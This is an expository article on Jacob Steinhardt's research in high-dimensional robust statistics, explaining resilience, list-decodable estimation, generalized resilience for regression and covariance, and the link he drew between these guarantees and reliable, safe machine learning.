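# Jacob Steinhardt's work on robust statistics: resilience and learning with outliers

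## Why did Steinhardt study learning from corrupted data?

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are wrong. Jacob Steinhardt, who joined the statistics faculty of the University of California, Berkeley in 2019, has worked on the high-dimensional case, where each data point is a long list of numbers and an adversary may have made up a fixed share of the points. With Moses Charikar and Gregory Valiant at Stanford University, he proposed a condition called resilience, which roughly means that deleting a small share of the good data barely changes their average. The work is mathematical, but Steinhardt described his wider aim as making machine learning reliable.

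A single corrupted value can greatly distort an ordinary average. If you replace one of a thousand measurements between 0 and 1 with one million, the average jumps to about 1,000.

### The game

Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) describe the problem as a game in *Resilience*, which appeared at a theory conference in 2018. Alice, the adversary, receives a set S of (1 − ε)n points in d-dimensional space. She adds εn points of her own and gives all n points to Bob, who cannot tell which are hers. Bob must estimate the mean of S as closely as possible, and Alice knows his algorithm in advance. The corrupted fraction, ε, is the share of the observed data that an adversary may choose arbitrarily.

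Without an assumption about S, Bob loses, because Alice can put her points a billion units away and he can't know whether the original data contained a few extreme members. The simplest assumption is a limit on the diameter of S. Bob can then discard any point very far from most of the others, and his error is at most of the order of ε times the diameter. But the diameter usually grows with the dimension d. For example, a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 has opposite corners √d apart, which is 100 when d is 10,000.

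The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* assumes an opponent who has read Bob's code, because a method that survives this worst case also survives every other kind of corruption, as long as the corrupted fraction stays small. Nobody has to guess beforehand what the errors will look like. The chapter acknowledges that the assumption may be more pessimistic than necessary for problems such as a faulty sensor or a contaminated biological sample.

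### What the adversary may do

Alice only adds points. Other versions of the problem let the adversary delete good points or replace them. Deletion alone does less harm, because removing a few points can shift the mean a long way only if the original data had extreme points.

Total variation (TV) distance measures how much replacement can change a distribution. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An adversary who may move an ε share of the probability mass can produce exactly the distributions within TV distance ε of the true one. Moving one point in a hundred counts as 0.01 whether the point moves an inch or a mile. TV distance is therefore a good model of large errors in a few points but a poor model of small errors in all of them.

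Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, also distinguish adversaries by when they act. An oblivious adversary corrupts the distribution before the sample is drawn. An adaptive adversary sees the clean sample before deciding what to change, so it can exploit chance features of that sample. The adaptive adversary is always at least as strong, and the two are equivalent only in the limit of infinite data. Alice is adaptive because she holds S before she picks her points.

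Some error that depends on ε is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. Suppose two candidate distributions for the good data lie within TV distance 2ε of each other. The adversary can turn either one into an equal mixture of the two, which is within ε of both. The learner then sees the same distribution whichever candidate is true, so even an infinite sample cannot distinguish them.

In one dimension, at least, the unavoidable error is small and easy to achieve. For Gaussian data, the University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025) shows that the median is off by at most roughly 2.5ε standard deviations, given enough samples. With 10% of the data corrupted, that is a quarter of a standard deviation. If Bob knows only that the variance is bounded, he can discard the top and bottom 2ε fraction of the points and average the rest, which gives an error proportional to √ε.

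### Why high dimension is hard

Suppose the good points follow a Gaussian distribution in 10,000 dimensions with identity covariance, so each coordinate varies independently with standard deviation 1. The squared distance from a point to the mean is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is about 10,000 and the distance is about 100. Almost every good point is between 97 and 103 from the mean, and none is close to it.

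Now suppose 10% of all the points are outliers, and Alice places them 100 away from the mean, all in one direction. They can't be identified by their distance, but they shift the average by 0.1 × 100 = 10 in that direction, where the spread of the good data is only 1.

Bob's position is a little worse than this, because he doesn't know the true mean and has to measure distances from some other point. If he measures from the contaminated average, the outliers are 90 away and the good points are about 100.5 away, so a rule that throws out the most distant points would throw out good ones.

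In general, according to course notes from the University of Washington, any distance threshold loose enough to keep the good points must be of order √d, so outliers can lie √d from the mean and cause an error of order ε√d. The best estimators achieve an error of order ε, regardless of d. The median doesn't necessarily solve Bob's problem either, because some natural extensions of it to many dimensions, such as the geometric median, have the same flaw.

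Along the direction Alice chose, her points sit at 100 while nearly all the good points lie within 4 of zero, but Bob does not know which direction to look in. A check for near-duplicates would catch outliers piled on a single spot, but Alice can scatter them if she accepts a smaller shift. The chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* says the key difficulty is that outliers can move the mean a long way even though none of them can be recognized as an outlier individually. Bob has to find them as a group, and the efficient algorithms do this by searching for suspicious directions.

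### From Tukey and Huber to Berkeley

Diakonikolas and Kane, in *Graduate Text in Algorithmic Aspects of Robust Statistics*, trace the systematic study of robust statistics to John Tukey and Peter Huber in the 1960s. The classical theory worked out how accurate a robust estimate could be for most common problems, but it did not supply a practical way to compute such estimates in high dimensions. Huber wrote that the running time of the known methods grew exponentially with the dimension, so that they "break down by failing to give a timely answer". He expected heuristics and judgement to deal with the problem and doubted that theorems would.

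Two groups proved him wrong in 2016. Ilias Diakonikolas and five co-authors gave an efficient estimator for Gaussian data with error of order ε√log(1/ε). With 10% corruption, this is about 0.15 times a constant, compared with the shift of 10 in the example above. Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala obtained an error of order √(ε log d) under a weaker assumption, bounded fourth moments, which limits how heavy the tails can be.

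Steinhardt was then a doctoral student at Stanford under Percy Liang. His first result in this area, a 2016 paper on crowdsourcing with Valiant and Charikar, showed that estimation can be possible even when most of the data are bad. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) extended the idea to a much wider class of problems. When good points are a minority, no single answer can be reliable, because an adversary can fabricate a second copy of the good points somewhere else and the learner cannot tell which copy is real. The paper proposes either returning a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate, or using a small trusted dataset to extract accurate information from the large untrusted one.

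The resilience paper grew out of dissatisfaction with the form of these results. Steinhardt and colleagues remark that Bob's strategy and its analysis tended to be complex and tied to particular distributions. They ask whether some simple property of S would guarantee that Bob can do well, and they propose resilience as that property. Steinhardt's doctoral thesis, *Robust learning* (2018), opens with resilience and goes on to efficient algorithms for mean estimation, stochastic optimization and clustering.

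Resilience was developed at Stanford. After his doctorate, Steinhardt planned to spend time at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, and at OpenAI before starting at Berkeley in the fall of 2019. At Berkeley he worked with Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao on generalizing resilience to other tasks and other kinds of error.

### The link to reliable machine learning

On his Stanford research page, Steinhardt said his main interest was designing learning algorithms that are reliable and that people can easily reason about. Two of the directions he listed there concern corrupted data. One is machine learning that is "provably secure against all attacks under a meaningful and well-defined threat model", where a threat model is a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. He contrasted this with systems that only withstand known attacks. The game with Alice fits this description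 closely because she controls only an ε share of the data, and a theorem about Bob's error covers every choice she could make, including ones nobody has thought of.

The other direction is "contracts" for machine learning models, which are formal guarantees that hold across many input distributions, so that a user can rely on a model without knowing which dataset it was trained on. A robust estimator has a modest guarantee of this kind, that its answer is within a stated distance of the truth if at least a 1 − ε fraction of the data is well behaved.

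Steinhardt wanted such guarantees before he began working on outliers. In his June 2015 essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, he argued that building an AI deserves at least as much thought as building a bridge, and that machine learning lacked the methods for it. He called its models opaque, monolithic, fragile and poorly understood. As an example of fragility, he cited a program for recognising names in text whose accuracy fell from 92% on one dataset to 58% on another that looked much the same. By "poorly understood" he meant that researchers could vouch for a model on data like its training data, but knew few usable conditions under which it would work on other data.

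Two months later he made a related point about contracts to a research analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project, which was then investigating risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015) records his view that computer scientists could verify only low-level requirements, such as a number staying within a range. He thought there was too little research on how to state complicated real-world requirements formally.

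The 2015 essay recommends research on learning human values, weak supervision, formal verification, transparency and the strategic assessment of risks, but it does not single out outliers. It touches on bad data only in the remark that people are often wrong about their own values, so any training set that tries to label those values fully would probably contain systematic errors. Steinhardt gives a more direct motive in his 2017 paper with Charikar and Valiant, which opens by criticizing most learning methods in practical use as brittle when much of the data is biased or malicious. The resilience paper also acknowledges a grant to Steinhardt from the Future of Life Institute, which was funding AI safety research at the time, and this is some institutional evidence of a link to safety. Steinhardt himself made the connection, but it is loose. His statistical work and the safety essay both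 value guarantees that hold under stated assumptions, but he did not describe a particular disaster that robust estimation would prevent.

Robustness in machine learning "can mean a million things to a million people", in the words of the University of Washington lecture. The theory of resilience deals with corruption of the data from which an estimator or model learns. In a Berkeley lecture, *Robustness and Model Mis-specification*, Steinhardt (2021) gave a closely related example, the Intersalt study, which compared salt intake and blood pressure across 52 centres. Four populations, two of them Brazilian tribes, were far from the rest. These were presumably real measurements, but outliers can have a large effect on a fitted line even when they are not errors or attacks.

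A model trained on clean data can still misclassify an image that someone has subtly altered after training, and robustly estimating a mean doesn't prevent this. Steinhardt also worked on this separate problem of test-time attacks with Aditi Raghunathan and Liang, using optimization methods to certify how a trained model behaves on altered inputs.

Cleaning the data does not fix a wrong model either. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt gives the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. Even with unlimited, error-free data, the best line depends on which part of the curve the data came from. He considered this important for safety because a system that learns human values has to infer something it never observes. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person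 simply enjoys boring tasks predicts the behaviour correctly 99% of the time but gets the values wrong.

The theory covers some kinds of distribution shift, where a model meets data unlike its training data. In the setting of Zhu and colleagues, the estimator learns from the corrupted distribution but its error is measured on the true one, which is formally a distribution shift. However, the two distributions must lie within a small distance ε of each other. The heart disease risk score in the same Berkeley lecture came from 5,209 residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, a predominantly white town, and it predicts inaccurately for other groups. That inaccuracy is not due to a small fraction of bad records, so deleting outliers from the Framingham data would not fix it.

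## When can the mean be recovered despite arbitrary outliers?

An estimator can approximately recover the mean of the good points, whatever the outliers are, if no small share of the good points has much influence on their average. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to 10 have a mean of 5.5, and deleting any one of them moves the mean by at most 0.5. With nine zeros and a 100, deleting the 100 moves the mean from 10 to 0. Resilience measures this sensitivity to deletion.

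### The definition

Steinhardt and colleagues define resilience for finite sets of points and for probability distributions. A set S is (ρ, η)-resilient around a point μ if every subset containing at least a 1 − η fraction of S has a mean within distance ρ of μ. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 are (0.5, 0.1)-resilient around 5.5, while nine zeros and a 100 are only (10, 0.1)-resilient around 10.

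The definition of resilience for distributions uses events instead of subsets. A distribution is (ρ, η)-resilient around μ if its mean stays within ρ of μ after conditioning on any event of probability at least 1 − η. Conditioning on an event amounts to deleting the probability mass outside it.

The centre μ is usually the mean of S, but it can also be the mean of the distribution S was sampled from, which differs slightly from the sample mean. The mean of S always lies within ρ of μ, because S counts as one of its own large subsets. Distance can be measured in any norm, and is Euclidean here unless another norm is named.

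The definition mentions only deletions, even though Alice adds points, because the effect of deletions depends on S alone.

### Why resilience is enough

Suppose that ε < 1/2 and that S contains (1 − ε)n points and is (ρ, η)-resilient around μ, where η = ε/(1 − ε). Bob searches the n points for any set S′ of size (1 − ε)n that is (ρ, η)-resilient around some centre μ′, and reports μ′. Such a set exists because S itself qualifies.

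S and S′ each leave out εn points, so their overlap contains at least (1 − 2ε)n points. The overlap therefore makes up at least a fraction (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε) = 1 − η of S, and by resilience its mean is within ρ of μ. By the same reasoning for S′, it is also within ρ of μ′. By the triangle inequality, μ and μ′ are at most 2ρ apart.

Bob never finds out which points were Alice's. Some of them may well be in S′, but they can't move its mean far from the mean of S. Bob needs an upper limit on ε, but he doesn't need to know ρ, because he can choose the most resilient subset of the right size, which is at least as resilient as S.

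Zhu and colleagues give a version of the proof for distributions. If two distributions are within TV distance η of each other, deleting an η fraction of the mass from either one can produce the same midpoint distribution. When both are (ρ, η)-resilient, both means lie within ρ of the midpoint's mean and so within 2ρ of each other. This version also covers an adversary who replaces good data. If the adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the data, two candidates for the true distribution can be 2ε apart in TV distance, so η must be at least 2ε. With 10% corruption, the distribution must be resilient to deleting 20% of the data, compared with about 11% when the adversary can only add data.

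The proof shows that the corrupted data contain enough information to estimate the mean, but Bob's search takes exponential time. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 90 points out of 100, and more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 900 out of 1,000. The practical algorithms avoid this search by working with variances.

Steinhardt and colleagues point out that resilience in Euclidean distance was already implicit in the 2016 paper by Diakonikolas and co-authors, and that Jerry Li's 2017 work on sparse estimation contains a version for a different norm. Both also used stronger conditions. Li had in effect established resilience but still used a separate lemma to show that estimation was possible, which suggests that nobody had noticed resilience was sufficient by itself.

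### An example with 100 points

Suppose Bob receives 100 points, 90 of them good, and knows that the good ones have standard deviation at most σ in every direction. He looks for 90 points with this property and reports their mean. Any two sets of 90 share at least 80 points, so η = 10/90 = 1/9. To find ρ, he works out how far the mean of 90 such points can move when 10 of them are deleted.

Put the mean of the 90 points at zero and consider only positions along the line in which the mean moves. If the kept points average m on this line, the deleted points must balance them, so their average is −m(1 − η)/η. With 80 points kept and 10 deleted, the deleted ones lie on average eight times as far from zero, on the other side. The variance along the line is smallest when all the kept points sit at one spot and all the deleted points at another, which gives

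(1 − η)m² + η · m²(1 − η)²/η² = m²(1 − η)/η.

The variance is at most σ², so the shift m is at most σ√(η/(1 − η)). For η = 1/9, this bound is σ/√8, or about 0.354σ, and deleting fewer than 10 points gives a smaller bound. Both the good set and Bob's set are therefore (0.354σ, 1/9)-resilient, so his error is at most about 0.71σ.

The number of dimensions does not appear in the derivation, which looks at the data along a single line. It can still affect the guarantee through σ, because σ is calculated from the 90 points rather than from the distribution they came from. If the 90 points come from the 10,000-dimensional Gaussian described earlier, each is about 100 from the centre. In the direction of any one point, that point alone adds about 100²/90, or 111, to the variance, so σ is more than 10 and the guarantee is poor. With a much larger sample, σ falls close to 1 and Bob's error is at most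 about 0.7, whereas Alice could shift the plain average by 10.

### Thin tails

The balancing step in the example applies to any distribution. Deleting an η fraction of the mass shifts the mean by η/(1 − η) times the distance between the original mean and the mean of the deleted part. The most damaging deletion therefore removes the most extreme η fraction in some direction.

From this, Steinhardt and colleagues show that a distribution is (ρ, η)-resilient around its mean exactly when, in every direction, the most extreme η fraction of its mass lies on average at most ρ(1 − η)/η from the mean. In other words, its tails are thin in every direction. In the 100-point example, the ten most extreme good points in any direction are on average at most 8 × 0.354σ, or about 2.8σ, from the mean.

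Any assumption about tails now gives an error bound. If the variance in every direction is at most σ², the mean of the most extreme η fraction of points in any direction is within σ/√η of the overall mean. Multiplying by η gives a ρ of order σ√η.

For k above 2, bounded kth moments are a stronger assumption than bounded variance. The assumption is that the average kth power of the distance from the mean along any direction is at most some σₖᵏ. Within the most extreme η fraction of points, the average kth power is then at most σₖᵏ/η, so the average distance is at most σₖ/η^(1/k), and ρ is of order σₖη^(1 − 1/k).

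For a Gaussian, the most extreme η fraction starts at roughly √(2 log(1/η)) standard deviations from the mean and thins out quickly beyond that, so ρ is of order η√log(1/η). When ε is small, η = ε/(1 − ε) is nearly equal to ε, and Bob's error follows the same rates. The table omits constant factors.

| Assumption about the good data | Order of the error | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.32 | 0.10 |
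| Bounded kth moments (numbers for k = 4, σₖ = 1) | ε^(1 − 1/k) | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.15 | 0.02 |

No estimator can achieve a better error rate than √ε if it can assume only bounded variance. Bahng and Zhang (2026) show this in *Robust Statistics* with a two-point distribution. For ε = 0.1, suppose 90% of the data are at 0 and 10% are at 3.16. The points at 3.16 may all be outliers, in which case the true mean is 0, or all the data may be genuine, in which case the mean is 0.316 and the variance is 0.9. Both explanations satisfy a variance bound of 1, so any estimate is off by at least 0.158 under one of them.

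For bounded kth moments, the University of Washington's *Some open problems in robust statistics (and friends)* (2025) also gives ε^(1 − 1/k) as the correct order. For Gaussians, Bahng and Zhang put the best possible error at order ε, so the resilience bound is too large by a factor of √log(1/ε), which is about 1.5 at 10% corruption and 2.1 at 1%. Resilience uses only the thinness of the tails, so a specialised estimator can do better by using the whole shape of the Gaussian curve. Steinhardt claims in his thesis that resilience gives tight bounds in many cases, which seems accurate, though the Gaussian is an exception.

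### When most of the data is bad

The overlap argument fails when the good points make up a fraction α below one half, because two sets of αn points need not overlap. No method can then guarantee a single accurate estimate, because Alice can add shifted copies of S that are just as resilient. If α is one fifth, she can add four. The University of Washington's *Introduction to list-decodable learning* (2025) uses this construction to show that a list of fewer than ⌊1/α⌋ candidates can miss the true mean by any distance.

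Bob can still produce a list of at most 2/α candidates, one of which is close to the true mean. Charikar and colleagues had already shown that short lists are possible. Resilience gives a simple way to construct one, again assuming Bob has unlimited computing time.

Assume that S is (ρ, α/4)-resilient around μ. Deleting a small fraction of S then can't move the mean far, so the deleted points can't be very far from μ on average. By the balancing rule, every subset containing at least an α/4 fraction of S has a mean within 8ρ/α of μ.

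Bob now collects non-overlapping sets of at least αn/2 points each. He accepts a set if it has a centre such that every subset containing at least an α/2 fraction of its points has a mean within 8ρ/α of that centre. He stops when he can't add another. Because the sets don't overlap, there are at most 2/α of them, and he reports their centres.

Fewer than αn/2 points of S can remain outside Bob's collection. Otherwise, the remaining points would form another acceptable set, since any α/2 fraction of them would be at least an α/4 fraction of S and would have a mean close to μ. So the collection contains at least αn/2 points of S. Since it holds at most n points in total, at least one of Bob's sets must have an α/2 fraction or more of its points in S.

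That set and S share at least α²n/4 points, which is an α/4 fraction of S. The mean of the shared points is therefore within 8ρ/α of both μ and the set's centre, so one of Bob's candidates is at most 16ρ/α from μ.

If a fraction α = 1/5 of the data is good, Bob reports at most 10 candidates, and Alice can force him to report at least 5. Steinhardt and colleagues have him pick one at random, which succeeds with probability at least α/2, or 10% here. Bahng and Zhang note that a single point known to be clean can be enough to select the right candidate, even though one point is too noisy to estimate the mean. The list is also useful for clustering. If the data come from several groups, each group can serve as S, so the same list has a candidate near every group's mean.

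The errors are now much larger, of order σ/√α for bounded variance and √log(1/α) for a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. When 1% of the data is good, these are 10σ and 2.1, again ignoring constants. The error grows without limit as α falls, whereas when most of the data is good, it vanishes as the corrupted fraction shrinks. According to the University of Washington lecture on list-decodable learning, no list whose length is polynomial in 1/α can improve the order of the error in either case.

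### Applications beyond the ordinary mean

Many problems that don't look like mean estimation can be turned into it by representing the data differently. Suppose each contributor to a survey supplies a batch of k observations from the same distribution over m categories, except for an ε fraction who make theirs up. Steinhardt and colleagues turn each batch into a list of category frequencies. With five categories, the batch (2, 4, 2) becomes (0, 2/3, 0, 1/3, 0).

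The lists from honest contributors are resilient in the ℓ₁ norm, which adds up the absolute differences between frequencies. Bob can therefore recover the distribution to within a total variation distance of order ε√(log(1/ε)/k), where k is the batch size. With batches of 100, this bound is a tenth of the bound for single observations, because averaging within an honest batch makes large deviations rarer.

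Stochastic block models are random graphs in which the chance of a link between two vertices depends on the groups they belong to. In the version that Steinhardt and colleagues study, a fraction α of the n vertices is good. Good vertices link to each other with probability a/n and to bad ones with a lower probability b/n. The links of bad vertices can be arbitrary. The task is to find the good vertices.

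Each vertex gives one data point, a row of zeros and ones recording its links. The average row of a good vertex has a/n in the positions of good vertices and b/n elsewhere, so one can identify the good vertices from an accurate estimate of this average. With probability of order α, Bob recovers the good set with some mistakes, whose number divided by the size of the set is of order √(a log(2/α)/(α²(a − b)²)).

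This result is informative when (a − b)²/a is well above log(2/α)/α². The earlier method of Charikar and colleagues required log(2/α)/α³, which is ten times as much when a tenth of the vertices are good. However, their method runs in polynomial time and Bob's search does not, so the improvement is in what can be recovered with unlimited computing time and does not provide a practical method for large graphs.

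Steinhardt and colleagues also adapt resilience to low-rank approximation, which summarises data by a few main directions. Their condition, rank-resilience, requires that no direction of variation depend on only a small share of the points. A similar overlap argument then yields a summary whose error on the good data is at most twice that of the best summary with the same number of directions.

### What Bob has to take on trust

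Resilience is an assumption about the good data S, which Bob never sees separately from the outliers. He can check whether a candidate set is resilient, but not whether S is. If S isn't resilient, the set he finds may be more resilient than S and have a very different mean.

The mean is hard to recover when the real data include rare, extreme values. Suppose 1% of an insurer's claims account for half the total cost. Deleting them cuts the average claim almost in half, so ρ is nearly half the average, and the error bound of 2ρ is nearly as large as the average itself. An analyst who assumes a smaller ρ may discard real claims as outliers.

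A sample from a resilient distribution may not itself be resilient, as in the example of 90 points in 10,000 dimensions. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, in a large enough sample, all but an ε fraction of the points form a resilient set. Bob can treat the remaining points as if Alice had added them.

For distributions with bounded kth moments, Steinhardt and his coauthors proved a bound that requires about d^1.5/ε + d/ε² samples. In 10,000 dimensions with ε = 0.1, that is 11 million samples, ignoring constants, of which 10 million come from the d^1.5 term. They suspected that this term was an artefact of a crude step in their proof and that the true dependence on d was at most d log d. Zhu and colleagues later obtained a nearly linear bound. In the same example, even the original bound is lower than the d^(k/2) samples needed for the sample's kth moments to be close to the distribution's,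 which is 100 million for k = 4 and a trillion for k = 6.

When the good data have only bounded variance, the known proof needs about d log d/ε samples to ensure that all but an ε fraction of them have bounded variance in every direction. As of December 2025, it was still unknown whether a constant multiple of d/ε samples is enough, and the University of Washington lecture on open problems lists this as an open problem.

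## What if the errors are not outliers, or the goal is not a mean?

Resilience, as defined so far, protects a mean against a small share of arbitrary points. Many datasets have other faults. A badly calibrated sensor shifts every reading a little, and stuck pixels spoil the same few coordinates of every image from a camera. The analyst may also want a regression line or a covariance matrix instead of a mean. In a 2022 paper in the *Annals of Statistics*, Zhu and colleagues extend resilience to other errors and goals by combining it with an estimator from the 1980s.

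### The nearest well-behaved distribution

David Donoho and Richard Liu studied this estimator, the minimum distance functional, in 1988. Bob chooses a set G of well-behaved distributions, such as all those with variance at most σ² in every direction, and assumes that it contains the true distribution p*. Suppose for now that he has unlimited data, so he sees the corrupted distribution p exactly. He finds the member q of G nearest to p and reports the parameter that is best for q.

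L(p, θ) is the loss from using the parameter θ when the data follow p, and θ*(p) is the best parameter for p. The true distribution p* is in G, and Alice has moved it by at most ε, so it is within ε of p. Since q is the member of G nearest to p, it is also within ε of p. By the triangle inequality, p* and q are at most 2ε apart. Bob's loss, L(p*, θ*(q)), is therefore at most the largest value of L(p₁, θ*(p₂)) over all pairs p₁, p₂ in G within 2ε of each other. This largest value is called the modulus of continuity.

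The modulus can be calculated because it involves only pairs inside G, even though Alice may choose a p very different from anything in G. The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Bob can find q without knowing ε or the loss.

If the loss behaves like a distance, as the error in a mean does, no estimator can guarantee an error below half the modulus, at least for the two distances considered here, because Alice can always show Bob a distribution halfway between two candidates. For other losses, the modulus can be much larger than the best achievable error. Zhu and colleagues give an example from classification, in which ε = 5% and two candidates agree on 90% of the data. Under the first candidate, the remaining 10% are positive examples, with 1% of the data at position 1.5 and 9% at 2.5. Under the second, they are negative examples, with 9% at 1.5 and 1% at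 2.5. The best cutoff for either candidate misclassifies all of this 10% under the other, so the modulus is 10%. But a cutoff at 2 misclassifies only 1% of the data under either candidate.

### Two conditions for a general loss

For means, the natural choice of G is the set of resilient distributions, which has a modulus of at most 2ρ. For a general loss, Zhu and colleagues replace resilience with two conditions. Let r be any distribution obtained by deleting at most an η fraction of p.

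The downward condition is that the best parameter for p still has a small loss after any such deletion:

L(r, θ*(p)) ≤ ρ₁ for every r.

The upward condition is that any parameter with a small loss after a deletion also has a small loss on the whole distribution:

if L(r, θ) ≤ ρ₁ for some r, then L(p, θ) ≤ ρ₂.

A distribution with both properties satisfies generalized resilience. If two such distributions, p₁ and p₂, are within TV distance 2ε ≤ η of each other, they share a midpoint r that deletion can produce from either, as in the proof for means. The downward condition for p₁ guarantees that the parameter θ*(p₁) has a loss of at most ρ₁ on r. The upward condition for p₂ then implies that θ*(p₁) has a loss of at most ρ₂ on p₂. The modulus is therefore at most ρ₂, and so is Bob's loss.

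For the mean, resilience and the triangle inequality together imply the upward condition with ρ₂ = 2ρ. Other losses may not obey the triangle inequality, and then the upward condition is an additional restriction on the data.

### Linear regression

Suppose 1% of the houses in a dataset have a swimming pool, and Bob wants to know how much a pool adds to the price. Alice controls 1% of the data, and she replaces every house that has a pool with one that doesn't. Every record Bob sees may be accurate, but he can't estimate what a pool adds because none of the houses has one.

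Zhu and colleagues prove that no estimator can guarantee a small error under this kind of attack. In their example, the single input X equals b for an ε share of the points and 0 for the rest, and the output is exactly θX. Alice moves the ε share to zero. Slopes of t/b and −t/b now produce identical data. Whatever Bob reports, his average squared error is at least εt² under one of them, and t can be as large as you like. The inputs have thin tails in the usual sense, so thin tails in that sense are not enough for regression. The upward condition fails here because every slope fits the remaining data perfectly.

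The missing assumption is hypercontractivity, which limits the tails in each direction relative to the spread in that same direction. In its fourth-moment form, it requires that for every direction v,

E[(v·X)⁴] ≤ κ⁴ (E[(v·X)²])²,

where E denotes an average. Gaussian inputs centred at zero satisfy this with κ⁴ = 3. If X is 1 for the 1% of houses with a pool and 0 otherwise, both averages are 0.01, so κ⁴ has to be at least 0.01/0.0001 = 100.

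By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, deleting an η fraction of the points removes at most a fraction κ²√η of the mean square in any direction. For the Gaussian with η = 2%, this bound is about 24%, so most of the information in every direction survives. For the pools with η = 1%, the bound is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so Alice can remove all of it.

The rest of the proof uses ordinary resilience. Let Z be the residual, the part of the output that the best line doesn't explain, and take a single input for simplicity. On the full data, the product XZ averages zero. After a deletion it may not, and the original slope then has an excess loss (its squared error above that of the best slope for the remaining data) of

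(E_r[XZ])² / E_r[X²],

where E_r is the average over the points that remain. Hypercontractivity keeps the denominator from collapsing. The numerator depends on how far a deletion can move the mean of XZ, which is the question resilience already answers. If E[Z⁴] ≤ s⁴, the standard deviation of XZ is at most κs√E[X²], so its mean moves by at most the order of κs√(E[X²]η). Squaring this and dividing by E[X²] gives κ²s²η. With many inputs, matrices take the place of these ratios.

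The downward condition therefore holds with ρ₁ of order κ²s²η. As long as κ²√η is below one half, the upward condition holds with ρ₂ = 8ρ₁, and Bob's excess loss is O(κ²s²ε). The constants are not small. When the inputs and noise are Gaussian and 1% of the data is corrupted, the proof bounds the excess loss by about the variance of the noise, so it guarantees only that Bob's squared prediction error at most doubles.

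The minimum distance functional still clearly improved the rate. According to Zhu and colleagues, an efficient algorithm by Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018) had error O(√ε) under the same fourth-moment assumptions and needed a number of samples polynomial in d⁴ and 1/ε. The minimum distance functional achieves O(ε) with about d/ε² samples. At 1% corruption, ignoring constants, the error is 0.01 instead of 0.1. No estimator can do better than order ε under these assumptions, but the error falls to order ε^1.5 if the noise is independent of the inputs. Bob doesn't need hypercontractivity if he knows an upper limit on the coefficients and if the inputs have bounded tails and vary by at least a known amount in every direction.

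Zhu and colleagues gave no efficient way to compute this regression estimate. Bakshi and Prasad (2020) soon achieved O(ε) in polynomial time, using about (d log d)² samples. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives another efficient algorithm with nearly optimal error, which finds the coefficients without first estimating the covariance of the inputs. Even for Gaussian inputs with unknown covariance, it is unclear how few samples an efficient algorithm needs. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2019) used about d²/ε² samples to get near-optimal error, and *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) describes the best achievable trade-off between samples, robustness and accuracy as unknown.

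The same framework covers estimating a mean and a covariance matrix together. The loss on the midpoint r has to differ from the final loss, because a covariance matrix does not depend linearly on the distribution. Generalized resilience allows this by using a separate "bridge function" to measure the loss on r. With fourth moments bounded relative to the variance, the error is of order √ε for the covariance and ε^(3/4) for the mean, both measured relative to the true covariance. The number of samples needed grows only linearly with d.

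### Why a finite sample causes trouble

So far Bob has seen the corrupted distribution itself. In practice he has only n points drawn from it, and TV distance is no longer useful. A continuous distribution such as a Gaussian gives zero probability to any finite set of points, while the empirical distribution gives the sampled points probability 1. The TV distance between the two is therefore 1, however large the sample is. If G contains only continuous distributions, they are all equally far from the data, so Bob can't use TV distance to choose among them.

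One remedy is to weaken the distance by comparing probabilities for fewer events. For mean estimation, Zhu and colleagues use only events of the form "the data point lies beyond a threshold t in direction v". Over these events, a sample of n points differs from its source by only about √(d/n), so the total discrepancy is of order ε once n is around d/ε². That is 40,000 points when d = 100 and ε = 5%.

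Fewer events also mean fewer constraints, so two distributions that are close in the weaker distance may not share a midpoint. Zhu and colleagues handle this case with their mean-cross lemma. They take the direction in which the means of p₁ and p₂ differ most, with p₁ having the higher mean, and delete the highest ε fraction of p₁ and the lowest ε fraction of p₂. If the two distributions' probabilities of exceeding any threshold in that direction differed by at most ε, the mean of the trimmed p₁ is no higher than the mean of the trimmed p₂. Each deletion moved a mean by at most ρ, so the original means were at most 2ρ apart. For regression, the events compare the squared errors of two candidate lines, and a similar argument applies.

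The other remedy is to keep TV distance and enlarge the target set. Bob now tries to get close to the clean sample, as it was before Alice changed it, rather than to the distribution it was drawn from. An estimate that is good for a large clean sample is usually good for the distribution too. The enlarged set must contain the clean sample with high probability and still have a small modulus.

This is hard because keeping a sample's fourth moments bounded takes about d² samples. In a sample of n points from a standard Gaussian, a single point at distance √d from the centre adds d²/n to the fourth moment in its own direction. Zhu and colleagues replace x⁴ with a function that equals x⁴ up to a threshold and then continues in a straight line. The same point then adds only an amount proportional to √d/n, and about d samples are enough to control the total. Linear growth in the tail is enough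 for resilience, which depends on the average distance of the points there.

This is how they obtained the nearly linear sample size for mean estimation mentioned earlier. When the good data have identity covariance and bounded kth moments, Bob can search among all distributions whose covariance is only slightly larger than the identity. His error is then of order ε^(1 − 1/k) + √(d log d/n). Searching this set is also practical, because efficient algorithms exist for finding a nearby distribution with bounded covariance.

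### Small errors in every point

The Wasserstein distance W₁ suits sensor bias better than TV distance does. It is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. If every reading is off by 0.01, the W₁ distance is at most 0.01, although the TV distance may be 1. Here ε has the same units as the data and is not a fraction. A small W₁ bound excludes gross outliers, because moving 1% of the points a million units away produces a W₁ distance of about 10,000.

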